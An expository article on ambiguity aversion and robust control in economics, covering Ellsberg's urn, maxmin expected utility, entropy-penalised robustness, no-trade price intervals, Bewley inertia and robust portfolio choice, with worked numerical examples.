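# Robust control and ambiguity aversion: do agents who distrust their own models hedge or accumulate?

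## What it means to choose without trusting one model

Ambiguity aversion, from economics, and robust control, from engineering, are two accounts of how an agent can choose sensibly without trusting any single model of the world. A model here is a description precise enough to give every outcome a probability. A roulette player has such a model and good reason to trust it, a situation economists call risk. Someone who invests in a new industry has at best a few candidate models and no firm grounds for picking one. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers, other things equal, options whose value depends less on the unknown probabilities.

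An agent who distrusts its model can protect itself in two ways. It can hedge, by changing what it holds or does so that the outcome depends less on which model is true. Or it can accumulate, by holding more general-purpose resources in total than an otherwise identical agent who trusts its model. For example, an investor who sells shares and puts the money in the bank is hedging, while a household that spends less for ten years to own more is accumulating. Both look cautious and can end with a large bank balance, so they are easy to confuse. The standard mathematics of distrust implies hedging almost by definition, but accumulation requires further assumptions about time and about what the agent can influence.

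### Ellsberg's urn

The modern subject starts with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, a decision theorist at the RAND Corporation. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people choose in a deliberate and orderly way that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working paper behind their 1989 article, use the version with two urns. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, all black or red, in proportions unknown to the subject. Each bet names an urn and a colour, and pays $100 if the ball drawn from that urn is that colour.

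The usual pattern is that people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either colour from urn A to either colour from urn B. If a subject had a probability for black in urn B, the first preference would put it below one half. The matching preference for red would put the probability of red in urn B below one half as well. The two must add up to one, so no such probability exists. (A minority of people prefer the unknown urn for both colours. Their choices are just as hard to square with a single probability, but they are not ambiguity-averse.)

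Suppose the subject thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the subject values money at its face amount. The table gives the expected payoff of three ways to bet.

| Bet on urn B | If 30 are black | If 50 are black | If 70 are black | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 on black | $30 | $50 | $70 | $30 |
| $100 on red | $70 | $50 | $30 | $30 |
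| $50 on black and $50 on red | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

A bet on either colour alone could be worth as little as $30. A subject who bets on both collects $50 whichever ball comes out, so the composition of the urn no longer matters. Choosing the colour by flipping a fair coin also removes the ambiguity, but leaves exactly as much risk as in urn A. If the coin decides which colour the $100 goes on and the urn holds k black balls, the chance of winning is ½ × k/100 + ½ × (100 − k)/100, which is one half for every k.

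The gain arises because the two bets have different worst-case mixes of balls. An ordinary pessimist who is convinced that urn B holds 30 black balls values the bet on red at $70 and bets only on red. Wanting both bets suggests that a person has no settled belief about the mix.

### Uncertainty aversion as a taste for hedging

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, turned this into an axiom. An act is a course of action, described by what it yields in each possible state of the world. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, if an agent is indifferent between acts f and g, then for any known weight α between 0 and 1, the agent finds the mixture αf + (1 − α)g at least as good as f. The mixing happens state by state. In the urn example, if the ball is black, the mixture gives an α chance of what f pays on black and a 1 − α chance of what g pays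 on black, and likewise for red.

Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) uses a simple example to show why mixing acts is a hedge. Suppose there are two possible models and two lotteries with known odds. Act f delivers lottery 1 if the first model is true and lottery 2 if the second is. Act g does the reverse. An equal mix of f and g gives the agent the same combined lottery under either model, which removes all exposure to uncertainty about which model is true. Mixing with other weights removes part of that exposure.

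So "preference for hedging" is a literal description of the axiom, and Gilboa and Schmeidler use the word themselves. They object to the independence axiom of classical expected utility, under which mixing two acts with any third act must leave their ranking unchanged. In the urn example, the bets on black and red are equally good, each with a lowest value of $30. Mixing each half and half with the bet on red breaks the tie, because black becomes a perfect hedge worth $50 while red remains the same bet, worth $30. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, one that yields the same thing in every state. A sure $10 cannot hedge either bet, so mixing it half and half into each lowers both to $20 and leaves them tied.

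The axiom has three limits. Epstein (1999) points out that Schmeidler's definition belongs to a special setting, in which lotteries with known odds are always available for mixing, though other researchers have applied it to settings without them. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, show that an agent can satisfy a preference for hedging and still not prefer urn A in Ellsberg's experiment, if the agent also treats known odds pessimistically, and more severely than unknown ones. Finally, the axiom describes what the agent would like, which may not be available. Hansen and Sargent note that the set of acts the axioms rank is usually much larger than the set an actual decision maker can choose from. If a casino accepts bets only on black, for example, an ambiguity-averse gambler can only bet on black or stay away.

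### Maxmin expected utility

Suppose that an agent satisfies uncertainty aversion and the weaker independence axiom, along with standard conditions: it can rank all acts consistently, its preferences do not jump, and it prefers an act that is better in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that the agent then behaves as if it had a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, and gave each act f the value

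V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

Here E_p is the expected value under the distribution p. Under this rule, called maxmin expected utility, the agent computes the expected utility of each option under every model in its set C and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Conversely, anyone who follows the rule satisfies the axioms. Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its choices determine C uniquely. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

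The worst-case model for an option is the model in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. For the bet on black, it is the urn with 30 black balls, and for the bet on red, the urn with 70. A maxmin agent evaluates each plan under that plan's own worst-case model, without believing that any one bad model is true. A plan ranks well if no model in the set gives it a very low expected utility, which is why mixtures of offsetting plans do well.

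Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of the set C. It can be a collection of beliefs, none of which the agent is prepared to settle on, or the distributions that a statistician regards as possible. Under the second reading, the rule is the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. Hansen and Sargent also distinguish two kinds of distrust. In the first, a decision maker has a list of models and does not know what weight to give each. In the second, the decision maker knows the weights, or has only one model, but suspects that the resulting model is slightly wrong in ways nobody has written down. The second kind calls for a set of unspecified models close to a known one, and robust control provides a way to build that set.

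### An imagined opponent, on a budget or at a price

In engineering, robust control evaluates a control rule against disturbances chosen to hurt its performance. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe the economic version. The agent has a baseline model, its best single description of how the world evolves, and believes the truth lies near it. It chooses its policy as if playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who adds disturbances to the baseline. These disturbances may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent guards against wrong dynamics as well as a run of bad luck. The resulting policy limits how fast performance can deteriorate as the baseline becomes less accurate, but sacrifices some performance if the baseline is right.

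An unrestrained opponent would make every plan worthless, so the theory needs a measure of how far it has strayed. The usual measure is relative entropy. Let p be the baseline and q the opponent's alternative. Relative entropy is the average of log(q/p), taken as if q were true:

R(q, p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

Relative entropy measures how much evidence against the baseline an observation would carry on average if the alternative were true. It is zero when the two models agree. With a baseline of 50–50, it is 0.08 for an alternative of 70–30 and 0.69 for an alternative in which one outcome is certain. If the alternative gives some probability to an event that the baseline rules out, relative entropy is infinite. The opponent can therefore make bad events more likely but cannot introduce events that the baseline rules out, so an agent of this kind has no protection against them.

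The QuantEcon lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* describes two ways to restrain the opponent. U denotes the utility that a plan yields.

- Under an entropy limit, the opponent may choose any q with R(q, p) ≤ η, and the agent values the plan at the lowest E_q[U] in that range. This is maxmin expected utility with a particular set of models, a ball of radius η around the baseline.
- Under a penalty θ, the opponent may choose any q but pays for distance. The agent values the plan at the minimum over q of E_q[U] + θR(q, p). A large θ makes distortion expensive, and so describes an agent who trusts its model.

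For any one plan, a limit on entropy and a penalty on it can produce the same worst case. In QuantEcon's example, consumption is 2 or 1 with equal baseline probability, and utility is logarithmic. An entropy limit of 0.25 lets the opponent cut the chance of the good outcome from 50 percent to about 16 percent, and a penalty of 0.42 leads it to choose the same probability. The two match because the penalty is the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy limit. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) uses this relation to connect the games of control theory to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Across plans the two versions differ, because the penalty that matches a given limit changes from plan to plan.

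### Distrust as a penalty on variance

The penalty version has a convenient closed form. The opponent's best reply is to multiply the baseline probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−U/θ), so that bad outcomes gain weight and good ones lose it. Putting that reply back into E_q[U] + θR(q, p), the utility terms cancel and what remains is

value = −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)],

with the expectation under the baseline. To see what this does, suppose that θ is large compared with the spread of U, and expand. To second order,

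E[exp(−U/θ)] ≈ 1 − E[U]/θ + E[U²]/(2θ²).

Take the logarithm, using log(1 + y) ≈ y − y²/2, and drop everything smaller than 1/θ²:

log E[exp(−U/θ)] ≈ −E[U]/θ + (E[U²] − E[U]²)/(2θ²).

The bracket is the variance of U. Multiplying by −θ gives

−θ log E[exp(−U/θ)] ≈ E[U] − Var(U)/(2θ).

The agent values a plan at its expected utility under the baseline model, minus a penalty for variance that grows as the agent's trust in that model falls. This formula is exact when utility is normally distributed. Otherwise, skewness and higher moments also matter, but their weight shrinks as θ rises.

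Take a choice between 10 utils for sure and a gamble that yields 0 or 22 utils with equal baseline probability. (A util is a unit of utility, so these numbers already account for ordinary risk aversion.) The gamble has an expected utility of 11, so an agent who trusts the baseline accepts it. Its variance is 11² = 121. With θ = 50, the penalty is 121/100 = 1.21, which makes the gamble worth about 9.8. The exact formula also gives 9.80. The agent therefore refuses, giving up an average of one util under its own baseline, but would accept if θ were above about 60. At θ = 50, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome only from 50 to 61 percent. Ellsberg had similarly described his subjects as not expecting the worst, but acting as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate.

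The penalty and the entropy limit respond differently to the size of the stakes. If the payoffs are ten times smaller, 1 util for sure against 0 or 2.2, the variance falls a hundredfold and the charge drops to 0.012. The agent with θ = 50 now values the gamble at 1.09 and accepts, because with so little at stake the penalty keeps the opponent from distorting the probabilities much. An agent with an entropy limit just large enough to allow the same 61 percent chance of getting 0 values the large gamble at 8.6 and the small one at 0.86, and refuses both. Its loss is proportional to the standard deviation of utility, so it shrinks only in proportion to the stakes. In QuantEcon's diagram, this appears as a kink in the agent's indifference curve, the line joining plans it ranks equally. The kink is at the point where consumption is the same in every state, because the worst-case model switches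 there from overweighting one state to overweighting the other. It creates a no-trade interval, a range of prices at which the agent neither buys nor sells an uncertain asset. The penalty version is smooth at that point and has no such interval.

The closed form also makes distrust hard to identify in data. Control theorists knew the expression −θ log E[exp(−U/θ)] long before economists attached it to ambiguity, and they read it as extra risk aversion in an agent who fully trusts its one model. Both readings imply the same choices, so a refused gamble does not show whether the agent distrusts its model or is more averse to risk. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* reports that modest doubt about a model can have the same effect on choices and asset prices as very large risk aversion.

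### How much distrust is reasonable

The number 50 means little by itself, since θ depends on the units of utility. In *Doubts or Variability?*, the paper on which that lecture draws, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) set θ according to how hard it would be to tell the baseline from the worst-case model that θ produces. A statistician with as much data as the agent would compare the two using a likelihood-ratio test, which picks the model that makes the data more probable. The test can wrongly pick the worst case when the baseline is true, or the baseline when the worst case is true. The detection error probability is the average of these two error rates. It is one half when the data do not help to distinguish the models, and near zero when the test almost always picks the right one.

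In the gamble above, the test must distinguish a 50 percent chance of the bad outcome from a 61 percent chance. It errs about 36 percent of the time after 10 independent draws, about 14 percent after 100, and about 0.03 percent after 1,000. An agent with ten observations and θ = 50 is therefore guarding against a model that its data cannot rule out. But after a thousand observations the data have almost ruled that model out, and the agent's caution would look reasonable only with a much larger θ. Readers can use the error rate to check an agent's distrust against its evidence, though this leaves open what error rate a sensible agent should insist on.

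### Composition, total and control

So far, the agent has only picked from a menu. Real agents also decide how much to save and whether to change the world they are uncertain about. A farmer who lives beside a river and distrusts the flood records can move grain from the riverside barn to one on the hill, which changes the composition of the store. The farmer can also grow or buy more grain, which increases the total, or build a levee, which gives some control over flooding. The urn and the variance formula apply directly only to changes in composition.

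Suppose an agent divides 100 units of wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. Under the baseline model, the uncertain asset returns 5 percentage points more on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The agent cannot borrow, and its utility equals money. If it puts x into the uncertain asset, the variance formula gives an expected gain of 0.05x and a penalty of 0.04x²/(2θ). The best choice is x = 1.25θ, up to the 100 units available.

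| Trust in the baseline | Uncertain asset | Safe reserve | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| θ = 50 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| θ = 25 | 31.25 | 68.75 | 100 |

The safe reserve, meaning resources whose value hardly depends on which model is true, grows from nothing to more than two thirds of wealth, while total wealth stays the same. The agent has only sold the uncertain asset, but someone who saw only its bank statements would report a steady build-up of resources. Establishing accumulation requires comparing the agent's total wealth with that of an agent who is identical except in how much it trusts its model.

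The agent in the portfolio problem had no choice about the total. An agent has that choice only when it can give up something now to have more later. Distrust can then raise the total, as in QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, where a consumer saves more for fear that the forecast of future income is too optimistic. But the extra saving follows from how income and time enter the problem, not from the uncertainty aversion axiom alone.

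Control is a separate matter again, and Hansen and Sargent mark the boundary with a single equation. Let the outcome be

w = A + Bδ + Cε,

where δ is the agent's decision and ε is random noise. In a portfolio problem B is zero: buying a share does not change the prospects of the company, only the buyer's exposure to them. In a control problem B is not zero, and the decision shifts the outcome itself, as the levee shifts the height of the water in the field. An agent with that power has a way to deal with an unknown river that no bettor on Ellsberg's urn ever had. It may also distrust the power. In Hansen and Sargent's example B depends on unknown parameters just as A and C do, so the farmer who doubts the flood records may have as much reason to doubt the levee.

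## Refusing to trade: one-time choices under maxmin expected utility

A farmer who cannot stop the river from flooding may still be able to trade an asset that pays 1 if it floods this year and nothing otherwise. Suppose the flood records support any probability of a flood between 0.4 and 0.6. Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, worked out how an ambiguity-averse investor whose wealth is certain before the trade would trade such an asset. One example of such an investor is a banker in the next valley whose income does not depend on the river.

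### A range of prices with no trade

Suppose the banker is risk-neutral. If the probability of a flood is q, buying one unit at price p changes the banker's expected wealth by q − p. The worst case for a buyer is the lowest probability, 0.4, so a maxmin banker buys only at prices below 0.4. The banker can also sell a unit without owning one (selling short), collecting p now and paying 1 if the river floods. This changes expected wealth by p − q, so the worst case is the highest probability, 0.6, and the banker sells short only at prices above 0.6.

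| Price | Lowest expected gain from buying | Lowest expected gain from selling short | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.30 | Buy |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.15 | Hold nothing |
| 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | Hold nothing |
| 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Hold nothing |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Sell short |

An agent who trusts a single probability has no such range. With q fixed at 0.5, the gain from buying is 0.5 − p and the gain from selling short is p − 0.5, so one of them is positive at every price except 0.5. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1965 that the same holds for a risk-averse agent. Risk aversion makes the trade smaller, but the agent still trades unless the price equals the expected payoff.

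Risk aversion does not move the ends of the banker's range either. At a price above 0.4, a purchase loses money on average under the model q = 0.4 and adds risk, so a risk-averse banker has even less reason to buy. At a price below 0.4, a purchase makes money on average under every model in the set, and if the purchase is small enough, the profit outweighs the risk.

Dow and Werlang proved the result in Schmeidler's framework, where the weights an agent attaches to events need not add up to one. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, illustrate it with an asset that pays 3 in a high state and 1 in a low state. The agent gives the high state a weight of 0.4 and the low state 0.3. The remaining 0.3 could belong to either state, so the agent acts as if the probability of the high state were anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The expected payoff then ranges from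 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 to 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, and the agent does not trade at prices between those two values. The working-paper version of Dow and Werlang's article, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), also reports that the range widens as uncertainty aversion increases.

### The kink at certainty

The banker refuses to trade because a maxmin agent's indifference curve has a kink where wealth is the same in both states, which is where the worst-case model switches. At a price of 0.4, a buyer loses 0.4 in a dry year and gains a net 0.6 in a flood year. At a price of 0.6, a short seller loses a net 0.4 in a flood year and gains 0.6 in a dry year. To move away from certainty in either direction, the banker therefore wants at least 1.5 units in one state for each unit given up in the other. An agent who trusts q = 0.5 would make a very small exchange at one for one.

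The kink makes the banker demand a premium even on tiny stakes. Suppose the banker has 100 and logarithmic utility, trusts q = 0.5, and considers buying 10 units at 0.5 each. The banker would gain or lose 5 with equal odds, and would want about 0.125 as compensation for the risk. For one unit, that compensation falls a hundredfold, to about 0.00125. Distrust adds about 1 to the compensation for ten units and 0.1 for one unit, which is 0.1 per unit however small the purchase. Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019), in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity*, call this a first-order premium and note that it is one explanation for why some households own no shares.

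*Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (Anthropelos and Schneider, 2022) gives the size of the no-trade range when the set of models contains every distribution P that satisfies Σ P²/P₀ ≤ c, where P₀ is the baseline model. If c is not too large, the maxmin value of a plan is its expected utility under the baseline minus √(c − 1) times the standard deviation of utility. The agent therefore refuses to trade at any price within √(c − 1) standard deviations of the asset's expected payoff. In the flood example, a baseline of 0.5 gives the asset a standard deviation of 0.5. The models at 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to c = 1.04, so the range is 0.5 ± 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.4 to 0.6.

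The penalty version of robust control, which penalizes variance instead, produces no range of prices at which the agent refuses to trade. Neither does the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent puts weights on the candidate models and dislikes variation in expected utility across them. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) compare maxmin and smooth agents using an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1, with the probability of 1 being either 1/4 or 3/4. A risk-neutral maxmin agent holds nothing at any price between −0.5 and 0.5. A smooth agent who considers the two models equally likely trades at every price except zero, but in small amounts. At a price of −0.1 and with an ambiguity aversion coefficient of 10, this agent buys 0.04 units according to their demand formula, while an agent indifferent to ambiguity would buy the maximum of one. Refusing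 to trade over a range of prices therefore depends on the kink in maxmin preferences, and laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether human choices have one.

### Agents who are already exposed

The farmer beside the river has 100 in a dry year but only 90 if the river floods. Ten units of the asset would exactly cover the flood loss. Without them, the farmer's worst-case model has a flood probability of 0.6, which gives an expected wealth of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 100 = 94. If the farmer buys them at a price of p each, wealth is 100 − 10p whether or not the river floods. The farmer will therefore pay up to 0.6 per unit, while the banker would pay at most 0.4.

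An eleventh unit would leave the farmer better off in a flood than in a dry year. The worst-case probability of a flood would then fall to 0.4, so the farmer would pay at most 0.4 for that unit. At every price between 0.4 and 0.6, the farmer therefore buys exactly ten units. A boatbuilder who earns an extra 10 in a flood sells ten units at any price in the same range. The table shows all three at a price of 0.5.

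| Agent | Wealth before (flood / dry) | Trade | Wealth after (flood / dry) | Lowest expected wealth, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banker | 100 / 100 | None | 100 / 100 | 100, 100 |
| Farmer | 90 / 100 | Buys 10 | 95 / 95 | 94, 95 |
| Boatbuilder | 110 / 100 | Sells 10 | 105 / 105 | 104, 105 |

All three follow the same rule and end up with wealth that does not depend on the river. The banker looks passive because the banker's wealth never depended on it, while the farmer looks eager to trade. A risk-neutral farmer who trusted q = 0.5 would pay at most 0.5 a unit, so distrust increases the willingness to trade here. Anthropelos and Schneider prove more generally that if an agent's exposure is a multiple of the traded asset, then at every price in the original no-trade interval the agent takes exactly the position that cancels the exposure, and will pay more for it than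 an agent without ambiguity would.

The inertia disappears if the farmer also faces some danger that no available asset offsets, such as hail. No trade can then make the farmer's wealth certain, so a small trade in flood claims does not change which model is worst. For trades that small, the farmer behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with one pessimistic belief, buying flood claims below a single price and selling them above it.

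In a market, agents like the farmer and the boatbuilder trade with each other. Billot and colleagues observe that two maxmin agents in a two-state economy will trade unless each starts with the same wealth in both states. In the model of *Conservative Holdings, Aggressive Trades*, ambiguity-averse agents hold conservative portfolios, which leaves them with more capacity to bear risk and makes them natural buyers of risky assets when volatility rises.

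But more distrust produces more hedging only as long as agents distrust the world more than they distrust the hedge. Billot and colleagues describe a 2001 model by Mukerji and Tallon in which the assets agents need to share risk are themselves ambiguous. Suppose that when the river floods, the asset pays 1 with an unknown probability between one half and one. For the farmer, the worst case is that floods are likely and the asset pays half the time. Buying cuts the expected loss per unit from 0.6 to 0.3, so the farmer offers at most 0.3. For the boatbuilder, the worst case is that the asset always pays, so the sale gives up a gain worth 0.4, and the boatbuilder asks at least 0.4. They do not trade, although both would value the asset at 0.375 if they agreed on a flood probability of 0.5 and a payment probability of 0.75.

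### Bewley's inertia

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different account of agents with many models, in which the decision rule itself includes a tendency to stay put. As *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2012) describes it, the agent prefers one plan to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every model in the set and a higher one under at least one of them. If each plan has a higher expected utility under some model, the agent cannot rank the two. It then follows an inertia principle and gives up what it has only for something it prefers in this sense.

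A Bewley banker behaves like the maxmin banker, buying below 0.4 and selling short above 0.6, but the two farmers behave differently. At a price of 0.5, buying flood cover raises expected wealth under the model q = 0.6 and lowers it under q = 0.4. A risk-neutral Bewley farmer therefore stays exposed, while the maxmin farmer buys cover. In a passage that Billot and colleagues quote, Bewley wrote that his kind of uncertainty aversion could discourage insurance, while people with Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences "would be very apt to buy insurance."

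Risk aversion reduces the contrast when the set of models is small. Suppose a villager with logarithmic utility has 2 in a dry year and 1 in a flood, and can buy either full cover at a price of 0.5 or none. Cover guarantees the villager 1.5, which has a utility of 0.405. Going without gives an expected utility of (1 − q) × 0.693, where q is the probability of a flood, and this is lower than 0.405 whenever q is above about 0.415. If the models put q between 0.45 and 0.55, cover is better under all of them and the villager buys it. If they put q between 0.4 and 0.6, cover is worse under the most optimistic model and the villager does nothing. Dana and Riedel find a similar threshold for a whole economy with no uncertainty about total resources. Below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which agents insure fully. Above it, full insurance is no longer consistent with the inertia principle,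 and there are equilibria in which agents insure against known risks but keep all their ambiguous exposure.

So an agent who distrusts its models does not always hedge. It hedges if it judges each plan by its worst case, but if it requires all its models to agree before it changes position, it favors whatever position it started from.

### How much distrust the refusal reveals

Chateauneuf and Ventura show that the no-trade interval arises under weaker conditions than Dow and Werlang assumed. In Schmeidler's framework, it arises if and only if the weights on an event and its opposite never add up to more than one and utility is concave, meaning that the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Chateauneuf and Ventura restate these conditions as two attitudes. The first is a taste for perfect hedging, which means that if some mix of two assets yields a sure amount, the agent likes that amount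 at least as much as the less attractive of the two. Buying and short selling the same asset at the same price are such a pair, since half of each leaves nothing. An agent with this taste never strictly wants to do both, so its buying price cannot exceed its selling price. Refusing to trade is therefore a form of hedging, because holding nothing is the perfect hedge between the two positions. The second attitude, a taste for diversifying among assets that rise and fall together, amounts to concave utility.

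Refusal to trade can also come from what economists call first-order risk aversion, which involves no doubt about the model. Suppose an agent knows that the probability of a flood is exactly 0.5, but gives the better outcome of any gamble a weight of only 0.4. It values a purchase at 0.4 − p and a short sale at p − 0.6, so it stays out over the same range of prices as the banker.

Mukerji and Tallon, in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, separate the two causes by comparing two assets with the same possible payoffs, one tied to a draw from Ellsberg's known urn and the other to a draw from the unknown urn. Pessimism about known odds affects both. If the no-trade interval for the known urn lies strictly inside the interval for the unknown one, or shrinks to a single price there, the agent must prefer betting on either color from the known urn to betting on the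 same color from the unknown urn. This is Ellsberg's pattern, and it implies that the agent regards some event as ambiguous. The test works even if the observer does not know what the assets are worth to the agent. They also prove that an agent with the usual Ellsberg preferences who is risk-averse or neutral towards known odds will refuse to trade the unknown urn's asset over some range of prices, whatever formula describes its choices. A single refusal to trade is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion, and a comparison between two assets is much better evidence.

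### Orders placed before the price appears

The banker in the table sees the price before deciding. Real investors can also place limit orders, which fix in advance what they will buy or sell at each price. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that allowing limit orders removes everything distinctive about the banker's behaviour.

Suppose the price will fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and reveals nothing about the river. The banker could place an order that copies the refusal: buy one unit below 0.4, sell one above 0.6, and do nothing in between. Compare an order that buys below 0.5 and sells above it. This order makes an extra purchase with probability 0.1, at an average price of 0.45, and an extra sale with probability 0.1, at an average price of 0.55. If the chance of a flood is q, the two additions are worth

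0.1 × (q − 0.45) + 0.1 × (0.55 − q) = 0.01,

whatever q is. The second order is better under every model, so a maxmin agent chooses it, and so would an expected-utility maximiser who believed q = 0.5. The possible purchase and the possible sale hedge each other before the price appears. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that the equivalence survives risk aversion and informative prices, and holds for nearly all the ambiguity models that finance uses. For an agent with a closed, convex set of models, the belief that rationalises the order can come from within that set.

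Once a price of 0.45 has appeared, a maxmin agent who reconsiders the problem sees that buying has a worst case of −0.05 and wants to cancel the order. A limit order commits such an agent to the better plan, and without one it refuses to trade, as in Dow and Werlang. An agent who sticks to its original plan trades like an expected-utility maximiser even without limit orders. The no-trade result thus applies to an agent who evaluates each offer on its own. Evaluating a whole policy gives an agent more ways to hedge, and its doubts then have less effect on its trades.

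### Standing still with a risky portfolio

Inertia can also arise in investors who already own risky assets. *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility* (Illeditsch, 2011) studies investors who receive news that is hard to translate into future payoffs. Disappointing news, if reliable, lowers the expected payoff but also reduces the remaining risk. For some holdings the two effects cancel, so the investor expects to be equally well off however reliable the news is. The investor keeps such a holding over a range of prices, even though trading costs nothing.

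Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie, in *Information Inertia*, find a second effect, which does not come from a kink. An investor holds θ shares, each expected to pay m more than its price, with standard deviation σ. The investor's aversion to risk is γ. A signal s arrives, measured so that zero is neutral and negative numbers are bad news. The investor knows only that its correlation ρ with the payoff lies in some positive range. The value of the holding is the lowest value, over that range, of

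(m + ρσs)θ − ½γθ²σ²(1 − ρ²).

For bad news, a higher ρ lowers the first term and reduces the risk in the second. The worst case is ρ = −s/(γσθ), provided this lies within the range. Putting it back gives

mθ − ½γθ²σ² − s²/(2γ).

The signal now appears only in a term that does not depend on θ. The best holding is m/(γσ²), the same as if the signal were uninformative, although the investor is sure that it is informative. This is the extreme form of attenuation, but it applies only to the signal. The investor still trades when the price changes, because that changes m.

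### Producing a hedge

The farmer could become safe because the boatbuilder had the opposite exposure. If a flood hurts the whole valley, trading can only move the loss from one person to another. Mandler (2013), in *Endogenous indeterminacy and volatility of asset prices under ambiguity*, gives agents another way to become safe by adding an earlier date when they can invest in production.

Suppose the valley will have 100 sacks of grain next year if it stays dry and 80 if it floods. A sack planted on the hill today yields c sacks in a flood and nothing otherwise. Assume that utility equals grain and that a sack today is worth as much as a sack next year. As long as a flood is the worse outcome, its probability under the worst-case model is 0.6, so planting a sack is worth 0.6c. Once the flood harvest reaches 100, the worst-case probability of a flood drops to 0.4, and planting another sack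 is worth only 0.4c. If c is between about 1.67 and 2.5, the valley's farmers plant just enough to make the two harvests equal.

| Yield c in a flood | Planted by agents who trust q = 0.5 | Planted by maxmin agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 11.1 sacks |
| 2.2 | All they have | 9.1 sacks |
| 2.6 | All they have | All they have |

Mandler's agents have curved utility, so their choices are less abrupt, but the return to investment drops at the same point. Distrust leads the valley to plant more when the yield is 1.8 and less when it is 2.2. In both cases the valley aims for an equal harvest, which takes fewer sacks with a better technology.

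By steadying the valley's food supply, this kind of hedging makes its asset prices volatile. With equal harvests, a claim to one sack in a flood could sell for anything between 0.4 and 0.6 of the price of a sure sack. If the flood harvest is slightly smaller than the dry one, the price goes to 0.6, and if it is slightly larger, to 0.4. This also makes manipulation possible. Mandler reports that even a very small participant can gain by destroying a tiny part of its own endowment, because the price moves by a fixed amount. For instance, someone with flood grain to sell could burn a little of it and raise the price of the rest.

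Mandler's model has two dates, so people in the valley can choose how much to carry into next year. In Dow and Werlang's problem, wealth is given, and the no-trade interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 whether a banker has 100 or a million. The theory doesn't imply that either banker would have saved more or less if the flood records had been worse. Static maxmin theory can therefore predict that an unexposed agent stays out of the market and that an exposed one pays for protection, but not how much either accumulates.

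## Holding more in safe form: robust portfolios and liquid reserves

In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how an investor who trusts one model of returns should divide wealth between stocks and a safe account over a long horizon. The fraction of wealth in stocks should be

(μ − r)/(γσ²),

where μ is the expected yearly return on stocks, r is the safe interest rate, σ is the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) and γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly the investor dislikes gambles over a given fraction of wealth. The rule balances growth against risk. Putting a fraction a of wealth into stocks adds a(μ − r) to the expected return, and the risk costs the equivalent of ½γa²σ². The difference is largest at Merton's fraction. If stocks return 6 percentage points more than the safe account (the premium), volatility is 20 percent and γ is 3, the investor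 holds 0.06/(3 × 0.04), or 50 percent, in stocks.

### Distrust as extra risk aversion

Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, gave this investor an imagined opponent. Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, derives the resulting rule in full, but a simplified version shows how it works. The opponent can lower the expected return on stocks by h, at a price of h²/(2κσ²). The number κ measures distrust: the larger it is, the less the opponent pays. The investor's value is then

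a(μ − r − h) − ½γa²σ² + h²/(2κσ²).

The opponent does the most damage with h = κσ²a, so it distorts the return more when the investor holds more stock. Substituting this back gives a(μ − r) − ½(γ + κ)a²σ², and the best fraction in stocks becomes

(μ − r)/((γ + κ)σ²).

Distrust therefore adds to risk aversion. The opponent changes only the expected return because investors know little about it. As Pathak notes, investors can estimate volatility accurately from frequent price data. Their estimate of the average return improves only with more years of data.

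The table shows what an investor with wealth of 100 holds if the baseline premium is 6 percent and γ is 3.

| Distrust | Premium in the worst-case model | Stocks | Safe reserve | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ = 0 | 6% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| κ = 3 | 3% | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| κ = 9 | 1.5% | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

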